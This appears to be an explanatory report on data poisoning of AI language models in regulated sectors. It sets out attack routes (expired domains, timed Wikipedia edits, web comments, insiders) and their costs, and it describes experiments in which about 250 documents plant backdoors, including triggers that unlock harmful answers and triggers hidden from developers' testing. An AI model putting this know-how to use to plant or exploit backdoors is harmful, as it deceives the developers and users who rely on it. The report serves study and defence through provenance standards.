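# Data poisoning as a security threat to AI in regulated sectors: feasibility, attacker incentives and the case for provenance standards

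## How training data becomes a way to attack a model

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind the software agents that now do office and programming work. Such a model learns its behaviour from an enormous quantity of text supplied by its developer, the organisation that trains it, rather than from rules written line by line. So anyone who contributes to that text has some influence, usually far too slight to notice, over what the model later does. Much of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

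*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to image recognition, where researchers in 2017 digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures so that a classifier would misread signs that carried them. A fault planted this way matters much more in a model that summarises patient notes or screens payments than in one that writes birthday poems, and the hospitals and banks that use such models rarely assembled the training data themselves.

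### From web page to finished model

Training starts with collecting text. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a foundation that copies a large part of the web at regular intervals and gives the copies away. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that crawl collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains in sixteen days. More than a fifth of the addresses, 479 million, had not appeared in any earlier Common Crawl archive.

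Large developers add sources of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trained one of its 2026 models on more than ten trillion tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average a little shorter than a word). According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the text came from Common Crawl, the company's own web crawler, private datasets from third parties and users' conversations, subject to their privacy settings. Other models generated some of it, and vendors and hired professionals wrote more to order. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, along with printed texts and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two platforms for sharing code and data.

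Raw web text is mostly unusable, so developers filter it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a fairly typical process. The software first blocks domains already known to be malicious and keeps only pages that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese. A second classifier looks for prohibited content, another program removes near-duplicates, and two more models score the remaining text for quality. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or why someone wrote it.

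The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and habits of style this way. Poisoning exploits the same process. If one phrase follows another often enough in the training text, the model will tend to produce the second after the first, regardless of who wrote the text or why.

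A pretrained model continues text, and later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training begins with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software reinforces the attempts that succeed. People choose the data more carefully at later stages, which gives outsiders fewer ways to insert their own, but the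 datasets are also smaller, so a single document makes up a larger share of the whole.

### Who can add to the data

An outsider can try to poison a model by publishing text on the web. Anthropic points out in a plain-language account of the problem that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone's page might be used to train a model. The company thinks getting a particular page collected and kept is much harder for an attacker than writing enough pages. In one set of experiments, 250 poisoned documents, meaning texts that an attacker has written or altered for the purpose, were enough. Ordinary users also have a more limited way to influence training, because OpenAI and Anthropic train on some of the conversations that users let them keep.

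The later stages of training are harder to reach from outside. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume an attacker who can touch only the pretraining data, reasoning that post-training data is safe because developers usually curate it privately. That seems a little too optimistic, because much post-training data comes from people the developer does not employ. Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes engaging workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to test the model's safety. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, observe that an adversary could infiltrate such a workforce, but add that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than how practical it is to poison the web.

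A contractor could attack a model without writing any of the answers it imitates. Many developers train a separate reward model on people's judgements and use it to score the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how someone could add a few judgements that tie a certain phrase to a corrupted score. The reward model would learn the association, and later training would pass it on to the language model.

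Insiders have the most direct access to training data. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists material from the company's researchers as training data. An employee with permission to edit the stored dataset could change it after the filters have run, without having to plant anything on the web.

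### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a gardener invents a potato variety called the Ottering Blue. She publishes 300 web pages about vegetables, each of which switches from prose to a limerick as soon as it mentions the name. A crawler collects the pages, they pass the filters, and a developer trains a model on them. The model then answers general questions about potatoes normally but replies in limericks when asked about the Ottering Blue.

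The 300 pages are poisoned documents. The limerick habit is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger here is the potato's name. If a tester asks the model 100 questions containing the name and gets 80 limericks, the attack success rate is 80%. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. If the developer had trained only on the June 2026 crawl, that rate would have been one page in seven million.

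Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed strings from triggers that are a property of the text, such as its sentence structure. They also count attacks that have no trigger. Which kind of attack an attacker would want depends on their aim.

An attacker's crudest aim is to make a model's answers worse for everybody, perhaps by filling its training data with nonsense. This is probably also the least promising aim, because the developer tests the model before release and is likely to notice.

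Spreading a false claim to all users is subtler. The gardener could have written on her pages, in sober prose, that the potato comes from Derbyshire. The model would then repeat the claim to anyone who asked, without a trigger. Only a reader who already knew where potatoes come from would recognize the error, and a developer's tests would reveal it only if they included a question about the potato's origin.

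An attacker can also evade testing by hiding behaviour behind a trigger. The usual tests do not contain the trigger, so they can fail to reveal a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues note. The hidden behaviour may be anything from gibberish to compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In an agent, it may be an action, such as running a command or sending a message.

### Retrieval poisoning and prompt injection

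News reports often use "poisoning" for attacks that don't alter the training data, and specialists also use the word inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers reserve it for altered training data, while others apply it when an attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim the finished model. They call the second kind of attack model poisoning.

Retrieval poisoning targets the material a model looks up after it has been trained. Many organisations connect a model to a search engine or document store. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This is known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false document where the software will find it can corrupt the answer without affecting the model's training.

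In prompt injection, the planted text contains an instruction. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that this works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A passage the user wanted summarised can therefore act as a command. The attacker may type the instruction directly or leave it in a web page or document that the model will read later.

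The gardener's pages could be used for any of these attacks. If a chatbot looks up her page and repeats its claim that potatoes come from Derbyshire, that is retrieval poisoning. If the page contains a line instructing any chatbot that reads it to answer in verse, that is prompt injection. If the chatbot writes limericks without looking up the page, because it was trained on it months earlier, that is data poisoning.

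The difference between poisoning a retrieval system and poisoning a model matters most during cleanup. Removing a bad document from a retrieval system ends the attack, and if the system keeps a log, the operator can see which answers relied on the document. A poisoned model carries the effect in its weights, so taking down the original web page doesn't fix it. Every copy of the model has the same fault, and the developer must retrain the model or find another way to correct it.

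Text written to hijack a working chatbot can also end up in training data. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files from its July 2026 crawl that website owners had published for language models to read, and found these prompt injections in a few of them. Developers take training data from Common Crawl's archive, though the injections may or may not affect the models trained on it.

### How a bank or a hospital gets its model

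A regulated sector here means a line of business that a firm needs official permission to enter, and in which a public supervisor can inspect the firm's records and penalise it. Banks, insurers and hospitals are the main examples. Such a firm is always a deployer, an organisation that uses a model. It may also be a developer, depending on how it gets the model.

The simplest way for a firm to get a model is to buy access to one that runs on the vendor's computers. The firm is then exposed to any poisoning at any stage of the vendor's training, and it can inspect very little of that training. OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra names one public dataset, Common Crawl, gives the crawled sites only by broad category, and covers the private datasets in a couple of sentences. A hospital could not tell from this whether a particular page was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues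 also point out that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many of the applications built on it, so one planted fault might appear at dozens of banks on the same day. Connecting the model to the firm's own documents adds the risk of retrieval poisoning.

A firm can instead fine-tune someone else's model, which means continuing its training on the firm's own examples, such as past correspondence or coded insurance claims. The model still carries the risks from its earlier training. If the firm downloads the model, an attacker may also have built it with a backdoor, which Vassilev and colleagues warn can persist through a customer's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also gives any employee or labelling contractor who can edit the firm's examples a new way to attack the model. The firm can read these examples, or a decent sample of them, but it can rarely do the same for the pretraining data,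 because the leading downloadable models come without it. Olmo 3 is an exception.

Training a model from scratch on internal records gives the most control and costs the most. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices, so a hospital would probably build something much smaller. The hospital would no longer depend on the open web, but internal records contain a lot of text written by outsiders, such as patients' messages, referral letters, complaints and loan applications. Staff with access to the records system are also better placed than any outsider to tamper with the data, and each altered record has more influence in a small collection. Still, the hospital can know where every record came from.

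### Provenance and dataset audits

Provenance is a record of where data came from, when it was obtained and what has been done to it since. For a crawled web page, the record might include the address, the date of capture, the filters the page passed and the version of the dataset it entered. US and allied security agencies, including the Australian government's cyber security centre, recommend keeping such records in their joint guidance (ASD's ACSC, 2025). In a dataset audit, someone other than the team that assembled the training data examines the data or its records. The auditor might be another department of the same company, an outside firm or a regulator.

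In the potato case, suppose a journalist exposes the gardener's website a year after the model's release. A developer with good provenance records can look up the site's address and learn within minutes which models trained on its pages. Without those records, someone has to search trillions of tokens, if the company kept the text at all. An auditor could check that the records are complete and match the data. But neither the records nor the audit would necessarily have prevented the prank, because the recorded address, date and filter results would all have been accurate.

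## What it costs to get text into a training set

The example assumes that all 300 of the gardener's pages reached the developer's training data, which a real attacker could not guarantee. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of even one page could make that page longer, and the number of documents would hardly matter.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a vast literature had studied the damage from data poisoning by assuming that the attacker could already alter the training data. They asked whether an outsider could get anything into a widely used dataset, and how much that would cost.

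### Expired domains

Developers use datasets of captioned images to train models that connect pictures with words. Such a dataset can run to hundreds of terabytes, and most of the pictures belong to other people. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, the maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Every user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. A maintainer may have checked the pictures when compiling the list, but whoever controls a web address can replace the picture there at any time. Researchers call attacks that exploit this gap "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different pictures at the same address.

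An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying lapsed domain names. People lease domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can take over the name and every address on the list that belongs to it. In 2022 the researchers checked ten datasets for lapsed domains that were for sale. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 pictures respectively. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. (The paper's figures for individual datasets give a slightly lower range, from 0.01% to 0.61%.) Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of it, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year.

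A lapsed domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the list that links to it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and counted the visitors who were evidently downloading a whole list. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attempts, and the only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

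After the researchers disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published integrity hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check the hashes. The fix was only partial, because the maintainers of LAION-400M left the check optional and three datasets released after the paper had no hashes.

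### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia matters more for language models, and anybody can edit it for free. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an attacker who edits an article at a random moment will probably achieve little. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers them snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. If Wikipedia takes a snapshot before a volunteer reverts a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

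In 2022, English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied its articles in a predictable order over most of a day. Using the public record of past edits, Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. About a third of the reversions they examined came more than an hour after the edit. From the timing errors and reversion times, they calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have ended up in a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of these were higher than the estimate for English.

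The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Souly and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. A backdoor might need far less, since 250 documents were enough in their experiments. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to get 250 into a snapshot. That is still a lot of malicious edits to make in a day on a site where many people watch for vandalism, and the edits would then have to pass the developer's filters.

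Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public log of engineering work, records that in January 2026 the foundation dropped the mid-month snapshot and began publishing files from a new export system. Nothing in the log connects the change with poisoning, and Wikimedia plans to keep producing the older file of current articles. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but the attacker can still predict when the next snapshot is due.

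### The odds for a public comment

Most pretraining text comes from millions of unrelated websites through archives such as Common Crawl, rather than from image lists or Wikipedia. These archives store the text itself, so taking over a lapsed domain can affect only future crawls of that site, and one site supplies a tiny part of the text.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. They broke the chance of success into three parts:

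P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(text is captured) × P(text survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to text that has got past the previous stage.

To estimate the probability that a page accepts text, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

They used a simulation to estimate how often planted comments would end up in the extracted text, to avoid putting poison on real websites. In saved copies of pages that already had comments, they replaced the comments with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran software that converts a page's code into plain text and removes menus and other clutter. The new comments remained in the text 71.9% of the time.

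Finally, they put the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, a newer version of the same open dataset. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference.

Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, so an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 documents into the training data.

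An attacker would not choose pages at random, because about 97% of them have no comments. Trying only pages that take comments removes the first term, which raises the chance of inclusion to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and reduces the number of pages needed to about 6,300. Graf and colleagues give a more cautious range of 100,000 to a million pages, to allow for a lower chance of inclusion than they measured, and consider that many within reach of automated commenting.

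Pages with their original comments survived the filters at a rate of 7.2%, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for poisoned pages. The 5.5% therefore does not mean that the filters caught 94.5% of the poison. The filters score a page as a whole, and a comment is usually a small part of it. Survival also did not improve significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the filtering results as feedback. Whether a comment survives seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

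Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. By that comparison, comments give an attacker a larger opening than Wikipedia does, but only if the attacker comments on every available page, which would be about 70 million pages in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's from June 2026.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to automated advertisements and found that they almost certainly don't work as a way to get text into a training set. An advertiser pays a network, which places the advertisement on thousands of other people's web pages without asking each owner.

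Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. The researchers then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots filled, but about three quarters of them held a frame whose contents a browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser, only the advertising network's own suggested links and stray code.

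Comments can also fail after they have passed the filters. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues did this to several hundred poisoned pages for each of four kinds of attack, and checked what remained:

| What the attacker wanted the model to learn | What remained after rewriting |
|---|---|
| That one company or product is better than its rival | The claim, in 65.3% of pages |
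| To answer harmful requests when a trigger appears | The trigger, in 6.7% of pages; the harmful answer, in 70.0% |
| To produce gibberish when a trigger appears | The gibberish, in 1.2% of pages |
| To repeat its instructions when a trigger appears | The repetition, in 1.0% of pages |

Paraphrasing a passage keeps its meaning but removes most of its odd wording, so false claims in ordinary prose survive much more often than backdoors that depend on an unusual string of characters. Developers rewrite text to improve its quality, but rewriting may also turn out to be a better defence against crude backdoors than the filters are.

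### How far the comment estimate can be trusted

The figure of 6,300 pages is the most alarming number in this research, and several of the assumptions behind it favour the attacker.

The largest gap in the researchers' formula is moderation. They never posted to a live site, so the formula leaves out spam filters that block the comment and owners who delete it. They did show that a common blogging system accepts automated comments, but only on their own machines and with the default settings. Many of the real pages also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) had forms open to people without one. An attacker can create accounts, but that takes more work and gives the site another chance to detect the attack.

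The crawler also has to revisit the page. The researchers used pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so in effect they assumed that it would return to each one after the attacker commented and before anyone removed the comment.

A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long, so 250 comments would supply about 12,500 tokens. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, and each contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish. It isn't clear that a model would learn as much from a comment at the bottom of a blog post as from a document written entirely to poison it. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the training data, though 250 might still be enough if it depends on the number of documents.

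The two results also describe different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is one of the kinds of poison that rewriting almost completely removes. Graf and colleagues based their estimate on comments in ordinary prose. Combining the results therefore illustrates the scale of an attack but does not forecast it.

Varying the assumptions one at a time shows how much each one matters. The moderation figure is hypothetical because none of these studies measured it.

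| Assumption | Pages the attacker must try |
|---|---|
| 250 comments included, pages chosen at random | About 190,000 |
| The same, counting only pages that need no account | More than 800,000 |
| 250 comments included, trying only pages that take comments | About 6,300 |
| The same, if moderation removes nine comments in ten | About 63,000 |
| Comments totalling 420,000 tokens included, with no moderation | About 210,000 |

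With that level of moderation and the larger amount of text, the attacker would need about two million comments, roughly 340 times the most favourable estimate.

Filtering adds another uncertainty, because Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three published sets on text from a service that deliberately feeds errors to AI crawlers. They kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of that text, compared with 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3% of ordinary pages straight from Common Crawl. If only 0.2% of comment pages survived filtering, the number of pages needed would rise from 6,300 to more than 170,000.

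Zhang and colleagues found no sign that any of these filters removed text for being wrong. About two thirds of the code samples they checked from the same service contained a serious defect, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a published filter, compared with 95.0% of real code. An attacker would still have to get such code into public repositories, which the researchers did not try. They also did not test any commercial developer's private filters, which might be much better, but outsiders have no way to tell.

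### What has already got through

Zhang and colleagues also looked for junk that had reached training data without a researcher putting it there. Some people who object to AI companies collecting their work set traps that serve crawlers an endless maze of meaningless pages, or plausible text with errors in it. The researchers searched six monthly Common Crawl archives from the first half of 2026 for the addresses of eight traps, which their users had disclosed on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses. Nearly all came from mazes, which are mainly meant to waste a crawler's time, and 14 came from the service meant to poison models.

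Text that reaches a web archive must still pass a dataset's filters. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, takes its text from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched two portions of FineWeb, drawn from crawls that had picked up 36 pages from one of the mazes, and found one page. That is close to the 3% they had predicted by running archived pages from the maze through FineWeb's filters. The discovery is the most direct evidence in these studies that someone with no access to a developer can put junk into a finished pretraining dataset. However, the page was nonsense, and the researchers did not train a model to see whether it had any effect.

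An organisation with its own websites can work on a much larger scale. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates influence operations, examines a collection of pro-Kremlin news sites called the Pravda network in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. If those pages survived filtering at the rates Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary crawled pages, between 80 and about 6,100 would remain, depending on the filters. English news articles would probably survive at somewhat higher rates, since most of the ordinary pages were not in English.

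Other operations have had mixed results. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian site in 2023, but when DFRLab gave one of Meta's models the openings of the site's articles, the model did not reproduce the rest. DFRLab concludes that archived pages do not necessarily end up in training data. That is surely right, but this test is weak evidence for it, because a model can train on a page without memorising it word for word. A network of Chinese sites loads its articles through scripts, so Common Crawl saved blank pages instead. The paid press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and Common Crawl archived them. The same Meta model reproduced one of these releases, from a Chinese state broadcaster, almost word for word.

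### Who can afford to try

Almost anyone can afford an attempt. A student could have paid for the $60 attack on image datasets, and Wikipedia edits and public comments take time but no money. The owners of the crawler traps were mostly hobbyists and software developers, and they got hundreds of pages archived without the support of a large organisation.

An individual with some programming skill could plausibly post to several thousand pages, which might be enough to poison a large model if moderation is lax and the attack needs only 250 short passages. If either condition fails, the attacker has to post hundreds of thousands or millions of comments across sites that are trying to keep spam out. A dependable attack therefore looks more like a job for an established spam business or a state propaganda network. Such groups already have the accounts, websites or staff, so poisoning would add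 relatively little to their costs.

Nobody outside the developer can be certain of getting text into a training set, however much they spend. An attacker who targets a commercial model cannot see its filters or its training data, and may wait months for a release before learning whether the attack worked. But anyone can run an open project's filters in advance and search the finished dataset afterwards. Graf and colleagues also expect models in less widely used languages to be easier targets, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is available.

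## How many poisoned documents a model needs

Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be easier targets because they reason from the poisoned share of the text. Most earlier research on pretraining did the same. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to last through post-training, and that 0.001% was enough for simple attacks such as a backdoor that produces gibberish.

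An attacker would need a great deal of text to reach such percentages. If a model trains on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. Even 0.001% would take about 60,000 documents. On this view, a model becomes safer as its training data grows, because the clean text dilutes the poison.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published evidence against this view. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor hardly changed as models and their training data grew. The study was a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

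### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest.

For each model size, Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which made 24 combinations. Because chance affects the result of training, they ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

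Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This is a weak goal for an attacker, although it could make a model useless for reading pages that contain the trigger. The researchers chose it because they could test for it during pretraining. Nobody can detect a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers until post-training has taught the model to refuse, because before then the model will continue a harmful text as readily as any other.

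They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the model considers its own words improbable. If a model writes *n* tokens and gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent text has a low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from the ones before. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably less coherent.

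### 100 failed and 250 worked

Models of every size learned the backdoor reliably with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The table gives the results for models trained on the usual amount of data, with perplexities read from Anthropic's published curves.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
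| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), or about one in every 620,000 tokens the largest model was trained on. The poisoned share fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor did not get weaker. If anything, it was weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, the four model sizes ended with similar increases, between about 355 and 460.

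The timing also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 of them, whether the data contained 250 or 500 in total. This suggests that the runs with 100 documents may have fallen only slightly short of the number needed.

Comparing the four model sizes cannot isolate the effect of clean data. Larger models read more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples, and the two effects could cancel out. The extra runs on half and double the usual data are a better test because they vary the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. In those runs too, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, but the researchers ran them only for the two smaller models.

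### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, to check that the result was not specific to gibberish. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had saved copies throughout training, so the researchers could resume the original training halfway through and add poison instead of starting from scratch.

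The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though the models with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean text. Phrases similar to the trigger seldom activated the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended somewhat on how they were arranged. A model adjusts its weights once per batch of examples, and when the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. In one test they used batches that contained only poisoned examples, and the backdoor took four batches, or about 4,100 examples, to establish, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its original training.

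### Poison in fine-tuning data

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This experiment did plant harmful behaviour, but an attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data.

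They repeated the experiment, including the switch to German, on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. Whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues then searched by computer for a simple formula that fitted these results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo they obtained

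attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where *n* is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The total matters much less. To hold the success rate at 80% while *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the formula requires only about 17% more poisoned examples. It puts the actual numbers at 32 and 37, which is fewer than the experiments needed, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the amount. The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

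The number of poisoned documents a model needs stays nearly constant as the clean data grows, but it changes readily with other factors. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, cut the poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. An attacker on the web cannot choose the learning rate and probably does not know it.

### Clean training after the poison

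Backdoors fade if training continues on clean data. The German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further batches. The speed depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. In the Llama experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero when all the poisoned data came first and enough clean examples followed.

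Targeted correction worked much faster. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, 100 examples brought the success rate below 30%. However, a developer with a poisoned model would not know exactly which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did. Later experiments have examined whether a backdoor survives ordinary post-training.

### Why number might matter more than share

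Nobody has established why the clean data makes so little difference. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor, while every poisoned document pushes the weights in the same direction. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. This would explain why poisoned documents were less efficient when tightly packed, but they leave the idea for others to test.

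Clean examples may even help a model learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples alone could fail to learn a backdoor, but learned it reliably when clean examples of the same task in the same format were added. The poisoned examples are ambiguous because any feature they have in common could be the reason for the odd behaviour. The clean examples share all of those features except the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger is the one that matters.

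Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share is π; a stronger trigger is more conspicuous. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the data, the required strength is proportional to 1/π^(1/2), so reducing the poisoned share to a hundredth of its size means the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn new features, as modern networks do, the required strength is proportional to 1/π^(1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

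They present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of it. In their formula, the attacker still needs a stronger trigger when the poisoned share is smaller. A 22-fold fall in that share, like the one between the smallest and largest models in Souly and colleagues' study, would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, yet the same trigger worked throughout. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a document.

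Backdoors fade, which is a reason to doubt that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant however large the training set gets. In the largest of the 72 training runs, the model met a poisoned document about once every billion tokens. If someone scattered 250 documents through the 20.7 trillion tokens used for JoyAI-LLM Flash, the gap would average 83 billion tokens. With a long enough gap, the model might forget more between two poisoned documents than it learns from each, and then the share of poisoned documents in the training data would matter again. None of these studies tested how long that gap would have to be.

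The share of training data that is poisoned matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse for everybody. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on different proportions of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean data protects against this kind of attack because it lowers ε.

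### Later tests

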